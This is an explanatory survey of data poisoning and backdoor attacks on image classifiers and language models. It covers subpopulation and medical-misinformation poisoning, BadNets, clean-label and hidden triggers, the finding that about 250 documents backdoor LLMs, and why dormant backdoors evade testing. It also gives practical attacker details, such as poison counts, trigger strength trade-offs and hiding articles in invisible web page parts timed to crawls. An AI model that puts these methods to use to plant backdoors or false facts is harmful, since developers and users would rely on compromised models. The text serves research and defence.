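Attacks work much better when the attacker knows the victim's network, as the bullseye attack's fall from 85% to 8.5% shows. This knowledge also matters for gradient matching, whose 26% is an average over three kinds of network. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark, poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18 victims but only 8% of victims using VGG11, an older design. Making the poison with all three kinds of network at once raised the average to about 41%. The benchmark's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the older attacks. An attacker who can guess which few designs the victim might use still has a reasonable chance with gradient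 matching.

Researchers still use this benchmark, for instance to test the data-cleaning method in *SAGE* (2026). But an average over random targets hides how much success varies from one attack to another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the clean training data, the network design and the training method. They ran each of the 900 attacks eight times with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, higher than in the benchmark. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, while about 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

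Xu and colleagues could partly predict how hard an image would be to poison. They trained clean models repeatedly and recorded how often, over all the stages of training, the models labelled each image correctly. Images with low scores were easy to poison, with an average success rate of 93.83%. For images with high scores, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some of the wrong classes. This fits the two-dimensional picture, where a fish near the boundary needs less of a tilt to end up on the wrong side. Developers can compute the scores without knowing of any attack, so they can protect the most exposed inputs first.

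### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs belongs to the group that the attacker wants misclassified. If the model's accuracy on that group falls from $a$ to $a'$ and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by

$$p\,(a - a') \le p$$

Misclassifying one image in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and only if the target is in the test set, which an attacker would normally avoid. The measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 94% will vary by about 0.24 points, or 24 images, from one random test set of that size to another. No plausible improvement in measuring average accuracy would reveal a single changed answer.

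Poisoning that targets a whole group of inputs can be almost as hard to notice as poisoning that targets one. If the group makes up 2% of inputs, misclassifying every member lowers overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, or by 1.8 if the model used to get 90% of them right. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) developed attacks on such groups in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places subpopulation poisoning between attacks that degrade the whole model and attacks on known individual inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact inputs in advance, because the errors extend to members of the group that neither attacker nor developer has seen.

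Jagielski and colleagues score an attack by two changes in the error rate. Target damage is the increase inside the targeted group, which the attacker wants to be large, and collateral damage is the increase outside it, which should stay near zero. The attacker can define the group by known attributes, such as age and race in a set of portraits, or train a similar model and use a clustering program to find images with similar features. The simplest version of the attack then adds examples from the group to the training data, all with the same wrong label. Collateral damage stays low if the group is distinct enough for the model to learn a separate rule for it.

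On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images produced a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to the clean model's. The clean training set had 25,000 images, so the poison rate was about 0.5%. The researchers divided the images into 100 clusters, so the average cluster held 1% of the data, and a 74% error rate in a cluster that size would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.74 points. On a set of portraits to be classified by gender, 29 poisoned images increased the error in one group by 50%.

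Poisoning harms the most vulnerable groups much more than is typical. One experiment used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by education, race and gender. When the attackers added as many poisoned records as the targeted group had members, the error rose by 46.7 points in the worst-affected group and by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-affected groups. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group may therefore do much less damage than one who can choose the most vulnerable group.

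### False facts in language models

For a language model, the target is usually a fact or a topic, since people can ask about it in many ways. The best-known experiment is the medical misinformation study that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false articles about them.

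Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at the same poison rate. The 4.8% figure is an increase and the 7% figure is a total, so some of the harmful answers would probably have appeared without any poison.

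The poisoned models still matched clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried, probably in part because few exam questions depend on the claims the attacker falsified. According to NYU Langone, where the neurosurgeon and study author Eric Oermann works, an attacker could get such articles into a real training set by hiding them in invisible parts of web pages and timing their publication to coincide with known web crawls.

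Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, implies that about one alarm in five was false.

In later experiments, reported in *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts. When at least half of the versions were false, over 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false. Some commonsense reasoning also got worse, but overall performance did not collapse. This poison rate is far higher than in the medical study, though it is a share only of the text about the chosen facts.

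A model that gives a false answer doesn't always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. When asked directly to choose between the true and the false capital, the models chose the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a capital. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

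Some other facts passed the direct test but still led to more wrong choices in the game. So if a developer asks a model about a suspicious claim and gets the right answer, the claim could still affect the model's decisions.

Tian and Rizoiu also show that the measured side effects depend on the comparison used. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, than before. Almost all of that loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods, since the model scored only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on the corresponding true statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

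Their last experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. When a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The effect varied between three training runs, in which the claim appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

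## How does poisoned data teach a model a hidden trigger, and how much does it take?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker puts a trigger into some of the training examples and pairs it with the same payload each time. Ordinary training then teaches the model to link the trigger to the payload, because that is the easiest way to fit those examples. Researchers have backdoored image classifiers with poison rates from 0.05% to 20%. In language models of very different sizes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a simple payload, even when they made up about one part in 600,000 of the training text.

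### Marking and relabelling

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays another company to train a neural network. The customer chooses the network's design, gets the finished weights back, and accepts them if the accuracy on a private test set reaches some minimum, $a^*$. A dishonest trainer therefore has two aims, a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy that still meets this minimum. With $T(x)$ again for a triggered input, $y$ for the correct label and $t$ for the target label, the problem is

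$$\max \; \Pr\big[f(T(x))=t \;\big|\; y\neq t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[f(x)=y\big]\ge a^*$$

The attacker pursues both aims by changing the training data. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the poisoned training set as

$$D_{\text{poisoned}} = (D \setminus D_p) \,\cup\, \{(T(x),\, t) : (x,y)\in D_p\}$$

where $D$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ the part of it that the attacker picks. In words, the attacker takes some examples out, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to $t$ and puts them back. Gu and colleagues did almost the same, except that they kept the original images and added the marked copies alongside them.

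It wasn't obvious that this would work, because the customer has fixed the network's design. The attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and overrule the first, so a single network has to both classify clean images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 0.5% of clean images. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom-right corner. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of a true digit and a wrong target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also trained one network to classify every triggered digit as the next digit up, and this worked more than 99% of the time.

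They then backdoored a system that finds and classifies American road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three poisoned systems classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% before the attack and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% after it. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more in the system trained with the bomb trigger, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

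A dishonest trainer has more power than someone who can only slip examples into a dataset. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the error would settle. In the attacks they describe as successful, marked images made up at least 10% of the training set. Later experiments worked without changing the training settings or using that much poisoned data.

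### Why training finds the rule

Suppose a poisoned image shows a 7 with a white square in the corner but is labelled 0. Everything except the square suggests a 7. The model could memorise each such image separately, or it could learn that the square means 0, which fits all of them.

Logistic regression shows why training moves towards the second solution. If $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to an example's label, the example changes the weight between pixel $j$ and that label by an amount proportional to

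$$(1-p)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the pixel's brightness. The strokes of the poisoned digits fall in different places, so their contributions spread over many weights, and correctly labelled 7s push many of those weights back. The square is always in the same place, so its contributions add up. Clean images hardly resist, because the corner of an MNIST image is normally black. Where $x_j$ is zero, an image has no effect on the weight.

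For the same reason, the new weights don't affect the scores of clean images. Suppose the score for the true digit is usually 6 higher than the score for class 0. If each of the nine white pixels in the square has a weight of 1 for class 0, the square adds 9 to that class's score, and class 0 then scores higher than the true digit. On a clean image, those nine pixels are black and add nothing.

Deep networks have no single weight for each pixel and class, but Gu and colleagues found parts of their networks that responded to the trigger. The digit networks had learned first-layer filters that detected it. The road-sign networks had no such filters, probably because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when a sticker was present.

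The backdoor half of Khan and Abusaqer's experiment shows how much easier a consistent error is to learn than a random one. They used the same data and classifiers as for label flipping, with a 3×3 white square as the trigger and class 0 as the target. At a poison rate of 20%, both attacks put wrong labels on 1,600 of the 8,000 training images, but the effects on clean accuracy were very different:

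| Data and classifier | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Change in clean accuracy, 20% backdoor poison | Change in clean accuracy, 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.84% | −0.25 points | −7.05 points |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 99.61% | 99.56% | −1.15 points | −4.95 points |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 100% | −0.50 points | −0.75 points |
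| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.67% | 98.67% | −0.95 points | −5.00 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 99.28% | 99.39% | −3.30 points | −6.00 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.22% | 100% | −0.10 points | −0.20 points |

Across all the poison rates tested, attack success ranged from 96.67% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.15 percentage points of the baseline on MNIST and fell by at most 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The losses on Fashion-MNIST may be larger because clothes and bags fill more of the picture than digits do, so some clean images probably have bright pixels where the trigger goes.

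The random forest was the least affected by random errors but the easiest to backdoor. Voting among the trees can cancel out scattered mistakes, but not a pattern that most of them learn, and here a tree can learn the pattern with a single yes-or-no test of a corner pixel. Success hardly changed between 5% and 20% poisoned data, so 400 marked images were already more than the attack needed, though the experiment doesn't show how few would have worked.

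### How poison rate trades off against trigger strength

A weaker trigger needs more poisoned data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this trade-off exactly for a very simple model. Their data are two clouds of random points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in some direction, which acts as the trigger, and gives them the other class's label.

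In a linear classifier, this poison tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input then moves a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the tilt, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Seddik and Seddik compare this with a neuron that can also respond to the square of the distance along the trigger's direction. Its push grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the same success rate as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker therefore needs

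$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ (linear)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ (with the learned feature)}$$

With one-hundredth as much poison, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong against the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong against the neuron. In a test on data modelled on two MNIST digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger for both models, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear classifier and 97% of the time against the neuron.

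Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. The poison moves the boundary slightly towards one class and away from the other, so one class loses about as much accuracy as the other gains. The net loss is proportional to $\pi^2$, so halving the poison rate cuts it to about a quarter.

The calculation assumes that the neuron already responds to exactly the trigger's direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained the whole model, it found the direction only approximately, with 60% to 95% of the best possible overlap. Still, the result suggests that a network's ability to learn its own features, which makes it useful, also lets an attacker backdoor it with less poison. Khan and Abusaqer's results with linear models are consistent with this, because their trigger, a white square in a black corner, is very strong and they used plenty of poison.

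### Poison with correct labels

All the poisoned examples so far have wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, describes such "dirty-label" poison as often the easiest kind to detect. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that detecting it can take little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Among the 300 images whose labels the classifier assigned the lowest probabilities, about 20 were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone who sees the same pattern in the corner of several obviously mislabelled images has also found the trigger.

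In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger pattern only to pictures that really belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", the poisoned examples are birds with the pattern in the corner and the label "bird". This barely works on its own. Even with 25% poisoning (presumably a quarter of the target class), Turner and colleagues got above 50% attack success for only one class. The model can already predict the label from the bird, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern.

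In logistic regression, a training example changes the trigger's weights in proportion to $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the example's label. If the model gives "bird" a probability of 99%, this factor is only 0.01. If the bird is so hard to recognise that the probability is 30%, the factor is 0.7, so the change is 70 times as large.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder for a model to recognise before adding the pattern. One method used an image generator to blend each bird slightly towards another class. The other searched for small pixel changes that would most increase a separate classifier's error, as an evasion attacker would, but applied them to the training images. A person still sees a bird and accepts the label, but the model has trouble recognising the bird, so it relies on the pattern. Both methods produced working backdoors.

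Clean-label attacks, in which poisoned examples keep their correct labels, generally need a higher poison rate than attacks that change labels and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception, which poisons 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the whole training set, or 25 images in a set of 50,000. The attacker needs typical examples of the target class but doesn't have to know the rest of the training data.

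### Two meanings of "hidden trigger"

A trigger can be hidden like a password, in that only the attacker knows what it is. The white square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment would be hidden in this sense from a customer who only tests the finished model. But the square is plainly visible in the poisoned images, so anyone who inspected those images would find it.

"Hidden trigger" can also mean that the trigger never appears in the poisoned data at all. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, achieved this by adapting feature collision, the method that gives a picture of a dog nearly the same features as one chosen fish. Their attacker chooses a source class, whose images the model should get wrong, and a target class. Let $\tilde{s}$ be a source image with the trigger patch pasted on, and $b$ an ordinary image from the target class. The poisoned image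 is

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \;\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-b\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $f$ here gives an image's features and the condition stops any pixel from changing by more than $\epsilon$, usually 16 of 255 brightness levels. In one of their experiments, the source images showed slot machines and the target images showed terriers. Each poisoned image looks like a terrier and has the label "terrier", but its features resemble those of a slot machine with the patch. Training on these images moves the boundary so that patched slot machines end up on the terrier side.

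Ordinary feature collision works for only one picture, but a backdoor has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. The attackers therefore created many poisoned images together. At each step, they pasted the patch at random positions on randomly chosen source images, matched each poisoned image with a patched image nearby in feature space, and moved the poisoned image a little closer to its match. The poisoned images ended up spread through the region of feature space where patched source images lie.

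The researchers tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. The poisoned classifiers correctly labelled 98.2% of clean images, compared with 99.3% for clean classifiers. On patched source images, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. The BadNets method, using the same number of visibly marked and mislabelled images, lowered it to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this set-up.

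The set-up favoured the attacker, though, because the classifiers had only two classes and the victim trained only the last layer. Like ordinary feature collision, the attack weakened when the victim trained more layers. In a variant that matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% with one layer trained and 64.6% with three. With 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time using 400 poisoned images and 63% of the time using 1,000. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which is unrelated to Anthropic's later study with a similar title, presents the first hidden-trigger attack to work reliably on networks trained from scratch. While creating the poison, its attacker repeatedly retrains a stand-in for the victim's network and adjusts the poison to match.

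A defender can find a secret trigger by searching the training data for a repeated pattern, but only if the trigger appears in that data.

### 250 documents

Poisoning 1% or 5% of the data is realistic for a small image collection, but for a language model those shares amount to an enormous quantity of text. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

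In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published evidence that an attacker may need far fewer poisoned samples. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount.

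The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. A backdoored model should therefore write normally until it encounters the trigger, then produce nonsense.

They measured this with perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from those before it. A perplexity of 50 means the next token is as uncertain as an even choice among 50 possibilities. They compared what a model wrote after 300 ordinary prompts with what it wrote when they added the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

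The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number needed for this payload is between 100 and 250, but the experiment didn't test any numbers in that range.

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could have made up for the smaller share of poisoned data. The extra versions of the two smaller models help rule this out as the whole explanation. Their size stayed the same while the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and the backdoor was still about as effective.

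A second set of experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. At every rate, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The backdoor didn't reduce the model's ability much. One poisoned Pythia scored within 1 percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

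### Why the number mattered more than the share

A rough calculation shows why this might happen. At each training step, the model processes a batch of $B$ examples and moves its weights by the average of their pulls, multiplied by a number $\eta$, the learning rate. One poisoned example with pull $g_i$ therefore moves the weights by $\eta g_i/B$, and all $N$ poisoned examples together move them by about

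$$\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this expression. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to pull back the weights that control what the model does after the trigger. Correct labels do pull the weights back when an attacker flips labels at random. This argument is only approximate, since $\eta$, $B$ and the pulls all change during training and between models, and clean training gradually weakens some backdoors.

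Other results from Souly and colleagues mostly fit this explanation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. At a rate 16 times higher, it needed 20. A higher learning rate should reduce the number needed, and it did, but by much less than a factor of 16.

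The model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch, which the simple sum doesn't account for. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, though they say this needs further investigation. Examples in one batch are all processed with the same weights, so their effects may partly overlap. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would rarely have this problem.

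"Near-constant" is also more accurate than "constant". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with a payload that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They fitted an equation to the results, and it gives an 80% attack success rate at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations would fit almost as well, so the exact values mean little, but the growth is clearly very slow.

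Seddik and Seddik's theory only partly explains these findings, though they present it as an explanation. In their formula, the attack's success still depends on the share of poisoned data, which fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest of the 72 models. The trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong to work equally well, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory predicts that poison loses less of its effect as it becomes rarer than linear models would suggest, but not that it loses almost none.

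Adding more clean data is therefore a poor defence for developers. Collecting more data from the open web also gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

### Other payloads, other numbers

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest payloads to teach, because the model only has to produce random tokens after the trigger, without generating particular content or adapting to the user's request. It is also fairly harmless, because a user will notice nonsense at once. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and their main experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Today's leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, the largest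 size they tested.

The number of poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning has varied widely between experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of a whole model. About 23 poisoned examples reliably backdoored an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and 15 or fewer were enough for a model with 7 billion. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples led to an average attack success rate of 91%.

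Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed many more poisoned examples to make a model issue a malicious command alongside the one the user wanted. They ran 161 fine-tuning experiments in which they varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

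These experiments differ in their models, learning rates, triggers and payloads, so we can't tell from them which difference explains the gap between 15 examples and 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed has to be measured again for each kind of attack. In pretraining, too, 250 documents may be far too few for a more ambitious payload. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 documents to teach a model to run an attacker's command. After ordinary post-training, the model did so on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

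## Why does a backdoor stay silent until its trigger appears?

A backdoor is dormant when it has no visible effect because its trigger is absent. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and it puts every input through the same calculation. The part of that calculation that came from the poisoned data adds nothing or almost nothing unless the input contains the trigger.

A backdoor stays silent until its trigger appears in the model's input. The term "sleeper agent" makes this easy to misunderstand, especially when the trigger is a date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a model that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and dangerously when it is 2024. Its behavior depends on the date in its prompt, not the actual date, so a tester could set off the backdoor in 2023 by typing "2024".

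### The arithmetic of a dormant rule

In a linear classifier, the white-square backdoor stays silent because its weights are on corner pixels that are black in clean pictures. Working out the scores shows how many of those pixels it takes to change the answer. In this invented example, an ordinary picture of a 7 scores 9 for class 7 and 2 for class 0. Poisoned training has also put a weight of 1.2 for class 0 on each of nine pixels in the corner. If $x_j$ is the brightness of corner pixel $j$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, the score for class 0 is

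$$s_0 = 2 + 1.2\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9)$$

The model always contains the weights of 1.2, but in a clean picture they multiply zeros, so the sum is zero and the score for class 0 stays at 2. The white square adds 9 × 1.2 = 10.8, which raises that score to 12.8. The strokes of the 7 still give class 7 a score of 9, so the answer changes to 0.

A partial square shows where the sudden change comes from. The last column gives the probability of class 0 if the classifier converts scores to probabilities in the usual way and only these two classes matter.

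| White pixels in the corner | Score for class 7 | Score for class 0 | Answer | Probability of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2.0 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9 | 8.0 | 7 | 27% |
| 6 | 9 | 9.2 | 0 | 55% |
| 9 | 9 | 12.8 | 0 | 98% |

Each white pixel adds 1.2, and the answer flips when the total exceeds the original gap of 7. In a linear model, the abrupt change therefore comes from picking the highest score, not from the rule itself. An untidy digit 7 with a gap of 3 would flip with three white pixels.

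The backdoor has no effect on clean pictures with a black corner. Changing the nine weights from 1.2 to 0, or to 50, would not alter the score of any such picture, so testing a million of them would not reveal the backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If the clean data are always zero along the direction of the poison, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison.

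Real data rarely meet that condition perfectly. If a stray stroke lights up one corner pixel, class 0 gains 1.2 points, which usually makes no difference against a gap of 7.

Peinemann and colleagues also proved that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is large enough and the attacker knows some basic facts about the training. Clean examples counteract the poison only to the extent that they overlap with its direction. If there is no overlap, the required size in the formula for linear classifiers does not depend on the number of clean examples. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch such an unusual example.

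### Room for an extra rule

The linear backdoor works because the classifier has nine weights that it doesn't need for recognising digits. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general condition by asking how many extra rules a type of model could store without changing its answers on ordinary inputs.

Let $h^*$ be the correct rule for ordinary inputs, and let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be separate sets of unusual inputs, such as pictures with different triggers. The model type can memorise these sets if, whichever labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ someone picks for them, it includes a model $h$ with

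$$h(x)=b_i \;\text{ for every } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

where the probability is over ordinary inputs. The largest possible $k$ is the memorization capacity. For problems with two classes, Manoj and Blum proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. A capacity of $k$ leaves room for $k$ backdoors with different triggers at the same time.

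If the clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ input dimensions, a linear classifier's capacity is at least $d-s$. For example, if nine pixels were black in every clean MNIST image, a two-class linear classifier would have room for at least nine separate backdoors, one for each pixel. With many more unused dimensions, even a random pattern usually works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to see the data.

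Manoj and Blum also describe a case with no spare capacity. The classifier is linear, its boundary must pass through a fixed point, and ordinary inputs can fall anywhere in a solid region around that point. Any tilt of the boundary then changes the answer for some ordinary inputs.

This offers limited reassurance because the definition allows no loss of clean accuracy, while a real attacker can tolerate a small one. The simple model of Seddik and Seddik falls outside Manoj and Blum's assumptions, but its clean data also extend in every direction, and poisoning still backdoors a linear classifier with little loss of clean accuracy. Large neural networks have spare capacity anyway.

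The proof also gives a number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack, and this number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. This only roughly matches the later finding that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, because Manoj and Blum's number grows with the complexity of the model type.

### Directions that clean data hardly use

Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but which trigger works best depends on how the clean data vary. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that a trigger works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed.

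When clean data varies little in a direction, clean examples do little to counteract the poison during training, as with the black corner. Low variation also helps keep the backdoor silent during use, because clean inputs rarely move far enough in that direction to activate the rule.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found the same preference for low-variation directions in a ResNet-18 trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. They also found that making the trigger stronger in the training data can eventually weaken the attack. For one kind of linear model, they calculated how strongly the trained weights line up with the trigger:

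$$h(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in training, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison rate. As $\alpha$ grows, the value rises to a peak at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls.

In the digit example, suppose the attacker can submit corner pixels three times as bright as white. Weights of 0.4 would then add the same 10.8 points in training that weights of 1.2 did before. But in use, an ordinary white square would add only 3.6 points, too little to turn the 7 into a 0. The poisoned examples are also easier to fit, so they distort the rest of the model less, and clean accuracy rises. So if an attacker can use only a modest trigger in practice, using a stronger one in training isn't enough to make the backdoor both as quiet and as effective as possible.

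The squared response of Seddik and Seddik's neuron separates triggered inputs from clean ones more sharply than a linear weight. If the distance along the trigger's direction is typically 1 for clean inputs and 10 for triggered ones, the neuron responds about 100 times as strongly to triggered inputs, while a linear weight responds only 10 times as strongly. The squared response has a weight of zero in the clean model, so the poison creates this detector.

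### Inside a deep network

Deep networks mix pixels together in their first layers, so there may be no weight that always multiplies a zero. They can still keep a rule silent, because many of them contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. An invented unit for the white square could compute

$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9 - 5)$$

Five white pixels give $u=0$, and the full square gives $u=4$. If each unit of $u$ adds 3 points to class 0, the square adds 12 points, while five stray pixels add none, compared with 6 in the linear model. The model now classifies the 7 as a 0 only when at least eight pixels are white, so a partial trigger is less likely to activate this backdoor.

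Real networks usually spread such a rule over many units, but researchers can still measure its overall effect. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the experimenters ran correctly classified images through a backdoored model with and without the trigger. At a chosen layer, they averaged the features in each case, giving $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and calculated

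$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

The trigger moves an image's features along this direction, from the region where clean images lie into one that the later layers assign to the attacker's class. Clean images normally stay outside the second region, much as their corner pixels stay black in the linear example.

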